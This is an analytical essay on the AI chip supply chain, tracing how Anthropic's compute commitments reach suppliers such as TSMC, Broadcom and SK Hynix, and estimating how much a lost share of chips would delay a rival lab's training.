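Epoch AI expected longer waits to slow the growth of AI. It calculated that if each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait, OpenAI would get a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than around 2030 as its past trend implied. OpenAI's compute has since grown faster than that trend, partly because the leading labs have taken a larger share of the world's AI compute. The total grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, compared with an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, even though compute rents rose for much of that year. If suppliers could make as many chips as anyone ordered at no higher cost, growth would probably not have slowed while buyers were competing so hard.

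### What has Anthropic promised to pay for?

Anthropic's filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $452 billion by the end of 2030. The payment dates don't show when suppliers will make the chips, since a five-year lease on chips installed in 2027 requires payments until 2032.

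About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is conditional or can be terminated. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the filing's examples of conditions, such as "the counterparty's ability to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". A $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't lease a site. Another cloud company, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and the commitment to the chip designer AMD depends on agreement over prices and other terms. Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so nearly all of the uncertain capacity would come later.

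The least certain commitments may also add the most capacity. Amazon can build a data center with its own money and find a tenant afterwards, but a small cloud company may be able to borrow only because it can show lenders a contract with Anthropic. A data center built with such a loan probably exists because of Anthropic, but it won't be built if the loan falls through. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centers. His own company competes with them for tenants, but Anthropic warns of the same danger in its filing.

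Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts. Capacity available at short notice has usually been built already, so about half of that quarter's spending probably led to little new production. The short-term compute cost significantly more per unit than long-term compute, so it made up less than half of the compute. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, and other users could then rent the capacity Anthropic gives up.

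Anthropic secures buildings early for the data centers it leases directly, and puts off ordering accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This is a sensible way to avoid owning the wrong chips, but it means builders learn of Anthropic's needs well before chipmakers do, even though chipmakers need more notice.

### How one lab's orders reach suppliers

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its orders reach factories by several routes. Amazon's cloud is the oldest of the large routes. When the two companies expanded their agreement in April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026).

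Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of its Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, the cluster's Indiana campus had computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the chip, that is about 760,000 Trainium2s drawing around 660 megawatts. Without Anthropic, Amazon would have needed another customer willing to adapt large models to Trainium, and it would probably have ordered fewer of the chips.

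Rainier may have added little to the world's supply of accelerators in its first year. TSMC must have packaged many of Rainier's Trainium chips in late 2024 and early 2025, when AI chip designers were using almost all of its packaging capacity. If Amazon had ordered fewer, Nvidia could have used much of the capacity this freed. Rainier probably did add buildings, and it helped establish a second line of chips.

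#### Broadcom and the TPU

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has given the clearest account of Anthropic's orders. On its June 2026 earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan named Anthropic as the customer for over one gigawatt of TPU-based compute in 2026 and another five gigawatts from 2027 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). Anthropic had signed for the five gigawatts in April.

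Yet Broadcom had told investors in March that it had "fully secured capacity" of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and substrates for 2026 through 2028, according to a transcript on VectorShift. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expected more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027 and said the company had already arranged the supplies needed to reach that figure, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

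The order of events fits two explanations. Broadcom may have reserved the parts because it was already negotiating with Anthropic, so Anthropic's demand would have reached TSMC and the memory makers before anyone announced a contract. Or Broadcom may have reserved them for whatever customers it later found, and the April contract only determined who would get chips it already planned to make. The first seems more likely for an order of five gigawatts, since Broadcom would have taken a large risk by reserving that much without a customer in mind. Even so, a reservation doesn't show that TSMC added capacity to fill it.

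#### Borrowing against a lease

In November 2025, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing, although it did not have the money and its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies were able to raise because Anthropic had promised to pay rent.

About $34.5 billion of this is debt that Apollo and Blackstone arranged for more than a gigawatt of TPUs leased to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion without that protection, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part, although some of the difference reflects who gets repaid first.

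The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they pay for finished machines after Broadcom has already ordered the parts. The lease gives Broadcom more certainty that someone will buy the racks, but it doesn't pay for factories.

The other $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. A neocloud called Fluidstack will rent them and supply Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the loss if Fluidstack can't pay. Investors lent this money before construction began, so a lab's demand led fairly directly to new buildings. But the developers already controlled the sites and much of the power, and another tenant might well have taken them in 2026.

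Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier labs in the near term. If that is right, a new lab's money doesn't relieve the main limit on supply. Some of the labs' money also comes from their suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones, and that Microsoft had earlier committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. When Anthropic uses Google's investment to rent Google's TPUs, the money adds to demand only if Google would not have spent it on TPUs anyway.

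#### Offers to pay for memory factories

A customer can expand supply most directly by paying for the production line. Large technology companies have offered to do this for SK Hynix, the biggest maker of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026). They proposed investing in dedicated lines or buying the lithography machines, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. One offer was for the first phase of a new plant at Yongin in South Korea. The report, based on anonymous sources, doesn't identify the customers.

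SK Hynix was wary of letting customers pay for production lines, because it had plenty of cash and those customers might expect lower prices and first claim on the output. One source said available capacity was "essentially zero", so there was none to set aside for anyone who paid. Another said suppliers didn't want to risk backing the wrong competitor in AI.

A customer's money would therefore do little to increase memory production over the next year or two. A long-term promise to buy could do more, because memory makers have lost heavily in past slumps. They have discussed contracts that set a minimum and maximum price or require 30% to 40% of the payment in advance, which would protect them if demand fell after they had built a factory. Samsung said that some of its new contracts, unlike earlier ones, were binding.

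Even if a customer buys a lithography machine for SK Hynix, total chipmaking capacity may not increase. If ASML can't make more machines that year, the machine would otherwise have gone to another memory maker or to TSMC.

### What are suppliers building?

Suppliers have responded to demand for AI as a whole. TSMC plans to double its CoWoS packaging capacity between the end of 2026 and 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese report. The table combines that plan with the earlier estimates Epoch AI used, on the assumption that TSMC reaches its target at the end of 2028.

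| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Average yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,000 | |
| 2025 | 66,000 | 69% |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 97% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 41% |

TSMC would add about 65,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year, the same as in 2026, so its percentage growth would slow. Some orders are also going to other packaging companies, such as Amkor and UMC. Intel is offering its own process for custom chips from customers like Google and Amazon.

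In January, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, and it later raised this to $60–64 billion. For 2027, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS expected $90 billion. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. It used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it has decided to build more 3-nanometer factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in response to demand.

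Capacity doesn't always grow as much as spending does. Microsoft expected to invest $190 billion in 2026, but attributed $25 billion of that to higher prices for chips and other components. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Strong demand can raise a chipmaker's sales within months, but a shortage of machines may prevent it from spending much more on expansion that year.

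#### Whose demand persuaded them?

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has described how he decides whether to invest. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, he said, "I'm also very nervous about it." MBI Deep Dives' *TSMC's Green Signal* quotes him as saying he had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers, including all the cloud providers. The Reuters column *AI bull case gets its biggest booster* names Google, Amazon and Microsoft among them.

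Wei credited cloud providers, rather than any particular lab, with persuading him. Anthropic's contracts may still have been part of what they showed him, because Anthropic rents compute from all three. But the providers had other reasons to want chips. According to Stratechery, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta, which buys chips mainly for itself, kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding profitable uses for more, especially in its core business.

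By October TSMC had sent teams to American data-center sites to check these claims by seeing how construction was going and whether there was enough power. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC also considers cloud companies' finances, and that its estimate of demand still exceeded supply after allowing for these limits. TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

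A half-finished data center with a power connection gives TSMC better evidence of future chip demand than a press release does. Chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Anthropic's data centers could influence TSMC's forecasts before anyone orders chips for them, though no public statement shows that they have.

Broadcom comes closer to crediting Anthropic, since it names the company when describing its orders. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* says that Broadcom was increasing its own capital spending partly to expand capacity. But Broadcom depends on TSMC for wafers, so its investment can't remove the main limits by itself.

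### How stiff is the limit?

A quickly written essay estimates that AI compute triples each year because better chips multiply it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and wafers taken from phones and other devices by 1.8. A shortage of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits would hold back new factories until at least 2030. The three factors do multiply to about 3, but the essay gives no sources for them, so they need checking against other evidence.

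The estimate that compute per wafer grows by a factor of 1.4 a year is reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, and its performance per dollar by about 30%. These don't measure compute per wafer directly, but they suggest a similar pace.

The 1.2 is also a plausible description of the past. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, and it plans to put most of the new capacity into advanced processes. If a third of its capacity is advanced, and the total grows by 7% with all the growth in advanced processes, advanced capacity grows by 21%. But the one-third share is invented, and the plans to double 2-nanometer capacity and add 3-nanometer factories suggest that growth could be faster for a year or two.

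The factor of 1.8 can't last. The same estimate puts AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers at 60%, rising to 86% by the end of 2027, which is a factor of only 1.43. Even a rise from 60% to 100% would be a factor of only 1.67. With the other two factors unchanged, total compute would grow 2.4-fold in a year when AI's share rose from 60% to 86%, and 1.7-fold a year once AI was using every wafer.

The limit looks further away when measured across all advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimated that the four main AI chip designers used about 11% of these in 2025. If that share grew 1.8-fold a year, it would be 64% in 2028 and reach 100% during 2029. This estimate is later partly because it includes older processes, while the newest accelerators need 3-nanometer wafers. TSMC can convert some older machines, so the real limit is probably between the two estimates.

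Wafers diverted from phone chips are as useful to a rival lab as wafers from a new factory. If Anthropic's orders lead TSMC to give AI a larger share of its wafers, Anthropic can gain chips without OpenAI losing any. Reallocating wafers is the fastest way for suppliers to respond, but it will be the first to run out. It also requires enough memory and packaging, which the three factors don't include.

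Higher demand can still add some capacity when lithography machines are scarce. TSMC says it is getting more wafers out of its existing factories and moving equipment between processes. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that orders TSMC couldn't fill were going to other manufacturers and to packaging and testing companies. Supply is therefore not completely fixed even before 2030. But these gains are limited, and rivals' orders give suppliers the same reasons to pursue them.

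### Would hardware progress slow without AI labs?

People debating an AI pause have considered a similar question in reverse. Some opponents of a pause think chips and algorithms would keep improving while labs stopped training larger models. They expect this "overhang" would make AI advance in a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ended.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in 2023 and published later on the forum LessWrong, replied that a pause would also reduce demand for hardware, so manufacturers would invest less in designing chips and building factories. AI would partly catch up after the pause, but not to where it would otherwise have been.

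One commenter disagreed, and calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. This assumes three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, which is far too fast. At the 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured, the same money would buy 2.2 times as much. But the commenter's larger point doesn't depend on the number. Chipmakers would still have customers during a pause, because Nvidia also sells chips for video games and companies would go on using existing AI models.

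The essay's author cited the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers were cautious about expanding even in a boom, and would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. Others in the discussion attributed the shortage to physical limits on how fast anyone can build a factory, and to weak competition, which lets a company like Nvidia make more profit by producing less. One participant thought that demand affected hardware progress, but less than the limited supply chain and expertise did.

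Later events support the author's view of how important AI customers are. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia has reportedly planned to cut production of gaming chips to free memory for AI. Wei also spent months questioning cloud companies, which shows that TSMC adjusts its investment to the demand it expects. If all AI labs stopped growing, TSMC would surely build less.

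Physical limits matter more when demand rises than when it falls, because TSMC can cancel a factory much faster than it can build one. So chipmakers might invest much less if every lab stopped buying, but only slightly more if one additional lab started. The reply about companies using existing models also matters more for a single lab than for a pause, since many of Anthropic's customers could switch to a rival's model.

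### One more buyer in a sold-out market

A new lab's order doesn't change how much suppliers build when they are already building as fast as they can and existing customers still want more. This was roughly the situation for chips delivered in 2026.

Factories planned in 2026 for the end of the decade are different, because a chipmaker doesn't know how strong demand will be by then. Suppose it expects a 60% chance of a boom, in which existing customers want 150 units, and a 40% chance of a slump, in which they want 80. If it adds a unit of capacity only when it is at least 70% sure of selling the output, it will build capacity for just 80 units, even if customers are asking for far more today, because it has only a 60% chance of selling any more than that.

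A new lab wants 20 units if there is a boom, but would buy nothing in a slump. The manufacturer still builds 80, so in a boom the lab takes its chips from other buyers. If the lab signs a binding contract to buy 20 units whatever happens, the manufacturer can count on selling 100, so it builds 100. The lab wants the same number of chips in a boom as before, but all of its compute now comes from added capacity.

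The lab must be able to honor the contract in a slump. Anthropic's long-term commitments are large, but a quarter of the total is conditional or terminable, and a slump in AI would reduce its revenue. Google could pay for unwanted chips out of its advertising revenue. Suppliers and lenders may therefore trust a guarantee from Google or Broadcom more than Anthropic's own commitment, which would explain why so many of the deals include such a guarantee.

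A new lab could also change what suppliers expect from the whole market. In the example, if the lab's success raised the estimated chance of a boom from 60% to 72%, the manufacturer would build for the boom, adding 170 units instead of 80. Of the extra 90 units, 70 would be available to other buyers, so the lab would have increased its rivals' compute.

Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the figure at the end of 2025. This is strong evidence that customers will pay for AI, and Epoch AI expects such growth to make investors more willing to lend for later projects, including those of other labs. The platform behind Anthropic's TPU lease is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for frontier labs by 2028, and its intended customers include OpenAI.

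OpenAI alone would have provided some of the same evidence of demand. Its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and it would probably have had more customers without Anthropic. In January 2026, before most of Anthropic's growth that year, TSMC had also decided to invest much more.

A lab that can use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips also gives those companies a reason to reserve parts, and gives Intel a chance to sell packaging that Nvidia's current chips don't use. If that brings idle or new packaging capacity into use, it adds to the total chip supply once memory is no longer a tighter limit than packaging. If the custom chips use TSMC's packaging, they mostly compete with Nvidia's chips for it.

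Anthropic's orders in 2026 therefore probably have little effect on how many accelerators the world makes before 2028. They could have a much larger effect on factories that open around 2030, because manufacturers are still deciding how many to build. The size of that effect depends on whether manufacturers believe Anthropic will still be able to pay then.

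## How much do lost chips slow a rival's training?

How much a chip shortage delays a rival's next model depends on which work the rival cuts. A lab uses compute for inference, for the final training runs that produce its released models, and for research, which includes running small experiments, producing synthetic training data, and training models it never releases.

### How labs divide their compute

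Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the 2026 spending went to research and development, which includes final training runs. Downing reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers.

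The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and later figures for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese developers published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
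| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | over half |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic in 2025 come from press reports of internal projections. OpenAI spread the cost of some research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it meant three, OpenAI's R&D total would be $6 billion.

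OpenAI's split had become roughly even by 2025. Anthropic seems to have moved the other way, toward a smaller share for inference, though its two figures may not count the same costs. That shift is plausible because Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent serving customers rose from about $1.70 in 2025 to more than $5.40 in the first half of 2026.

Final training runs are a small part of AI labs' R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These estimates are rough. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for example, lowers its share to about 12%.

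Final training runs therefore accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If OpenAI had lost 1,000 chips and cut all its work in proportion, final runs would have lost about 70 chips and other research about 660. In the earlier invented example, a quarter of the lost chips came from training. That share was too high for final runs alone and much too low for R&D as a whole.

But one run can occupy a large part of a lab's fleet for months. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months of 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, so it had roughly 200,000 by mid-year if it grew at a steady rate. The run would have taken 20% to 50% of them. A lab that lost a site of that size just before such a run would have to delay or shrink it, even if final training is a small share of the lab's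 spending over the year.

### What gave way when chips ran short?

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the model first, and those paying $20 waited about a week while OpenAI added chips. OpenAI had already finished training the model, so the shortage delayed only customers. A month later, a new image generator became so popular that OpenAI limited its use and delayed its release to free users. Altman later said the company had also borrowed compute from research to meet the demand.

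In early 2026, Anthropic slowed service for paying subscribers at busy times, even though most of its compute spending in those months went to R&D. It could probably have helped its customers sooner by moving some chips from research, but it evidently preferred not to.

Dwarkesh explains this preference by saying that the leading labs expect their current models to look very poor within a year, so they are reluctant to give up research on the next ones. He says a lab that spends most of its compute on inference is acting as if better models weren't worth the investment, and would become something like a cloud company.

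Google made a similar choice when it gave DeepMind's research priority for compute and limited how much business customers could use Gemini. xAI also kept training after it gave up Colossus 1, but it had relatively few users to serve.

A lab may also use less compute for a final run even when it has more available. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to competition, which made OpenAI unwilling to wait while it scaled up the later stages of training, which would have taken more time and compute.

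Anthropic has postponed a training run for a reason other than the chip shortage, though someone who knew only the dates might easily have blamed the shortage. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Dario Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to work that included alignment.

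Labs probably protect research less than these cases suggest, because customers complain publicly about usage limits, while outsiders rarely hear about cancelled experiments. Still, no lab in these cases postponed a final training run because it lacked chips.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose a rival's compute grows by a factor g each year, and a new lab leaves it with a share x less than it would otherwise have had. The rival's fleet is then 1 − x times as large as it would have been. It still reaches every size it would have reached, but later. The delay is the time its growth takes to make up the missing part, so g raised to the power of the delay, times 1 − x, must equal one. Solving for the delay gives:

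Delay in years = −ln(1 − x) / ln(g)

At fourfold growth, a 10% loss costs 0.076 years, or about 28 days. A 36% loss costs about four months.

| Share of compute lost | Fourfold yearly growth | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 10% | 28 days | 35 days | 55 days |
| 25% | 76 days | 96 days | 151 days |
| 36% | 118 days | 148 days | 235 days |
| 50% | 183 days | 230 days | 365 days |

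The fourfold column fits Epoch AI's estimate of how fast OpenAI's compute has grown, and the threefold column fits the growth in OpenAI's spending. The threefold column would be the better guide if higher rents cancelled the gains from better chips.

The loss has to be measured against the rival's compute, not the new lab's. Suppose OpenAI would have rented all of Colossus 1, with its 300,000 H100-equivalents, if Anthropic hadn't. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its compute was still growing fourfold a year, it had about 3.1 million by May, when Anthropic got the site. Colossus 1 would then have been 9% of OpenAI's total, and losing it would have delayed OpenAI by 24 days. Measured against OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, the loss would have been 15%, or about six weeks.

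How much of this delay reaches R&D depends on what the lab cuts. For example, a lab might spend half its compute on R&D, lose 10% of its total compute, and be growing that total fourfold a year. If it takes all the lost chips from inference, R&D isn't delayed. If it cuts everything in proportion, R&D falls behind by 28 days. If it leaves inference untouched, R&D loses 20% of its compute and falls behind by 59 days. Even then, if final training runs use a tenth of R&D compute, the lab could run them in full by cutting its other research by 22%.

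### When the formula is wrong

If a rival's chip stock is growing, the new lab has to take more chips every year to keep the rival's proportional loss constant. If the new lab takes 100,000 chips from a rival that would have had one million, and never takes any more, the rival at first loses 10% of its chips and is delayed by 28 days. A year later the rival would have had four million chips, so the loss is only 2.5% and the delay is 7 days. To keep the delay at 28 days, the new lab would need to have taken a total of 400,000 chips from the rival by then.

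The formula also measures progress by fleet size. If progress depends instead on all the computing a lab has ever done, the delay builds up gradually. One year after a 10% loss begins, a lab growing fourfold a year has done 7.5% less total computing than it otherwise would have, and is about 21 days behind. The delay then keeps rising toward 28 days.

Growth may not be steady either. Epoch AI expects the leading labs' compute to grow more slowly once they use most of the world's supply, and the table shows that a given loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower. A new lab might also reduce the rival's growth rate rather than the size of its fleet. If the rival's compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, it is about three months behind after three years, and the gap keeps widening.

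The largest assumption is that compute alone determines progress. A lab can also improve its algorithms to get the same result from fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year. With fourfold growth in chips, the lab's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a 10% loss of chips delays the lab by only 15 days. But labs find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the algorithms fall behind too, and the delay is again 28 days.

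A lab behind the frontier can also make up for lost research chips by learning from other labs what works. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu expected labs that copy to need fewer experiments and to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. Copying doesn't help a lab at the frontier much, so OpenAI is probably less protected against losing chips than a follower is.

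### Paying more for compute

A lab with enough money can replace lost chips by paying more. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, when about half of its compute spending went to expensive short-term contracts. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026). At 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less, though some of that difference may come from using more compute per dollar of revenue rather than from higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. The shortage reduced Anthropic's profit, but there is no sign that it delayed training.

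A lab without spare money loses compute when prices rise, even if no supplier turns it away. If rents rise by 30% and its budget stays the same, it can rent 23% less. If compute grows fourfold a year, that loss delays the lab by 69 days. If half of its compute is on older contracts at fixed prices, it loses only about 12%, or 32 days. One new lab would cause only part of such a rise.

Dwarkesh thinks this disadvantage could become much larger. If an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100-equivalent, the chip would be worth over $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times what it rents for. A lab with no revenue could hardly bid for chips at that price. The figure depends on wages staying high after millions of these AI engineers arrive, which is doubtful. But even if rents rose much less, labs that already sell to many customers would be better able to pay them.

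### When lost service delays later training

Cutting inference protects the current training run but may leave less money for the next one. At Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of inference compute in the first half of 2026, cutting $100 million of that compute would cost the company about $540 million in revenue. After saving the $100 million, it would have about $440 million less for everything else. The same cut at OpenAI in 2024 would have cost far less, because each dollar of inference then brought in about $2 of revenue.

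The real loss would usually be smaller than these averages, because a lab can cut free users first, or raise its prices and lose the customers who valued the service least. Raising prices is easier when demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If the two started equal, supply would meet only about a third of demand a year later. But customers will pay more only if they can't get a similar model for less elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that autumn.

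Anthropic is especially vulnerable to lost sales because its compute bills are fixed further ahead than its income. It needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, and much of its revenue isn't under long-term contract, according to the company filing quoted in Rubio-Licht (2026), *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. If it turned customers away to keep compute for a training run, it might have to cut training a year later.

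Investors can cover the gap for a while, but they also consider revenue when deciding how much to invest. Google can pay for DeepMind's training from its advertising income, while OpenAI depends on customers and investors for nearly all of its money. Losing inference chips would therefore probably delay OpenAI's later models more than DeepMind's.
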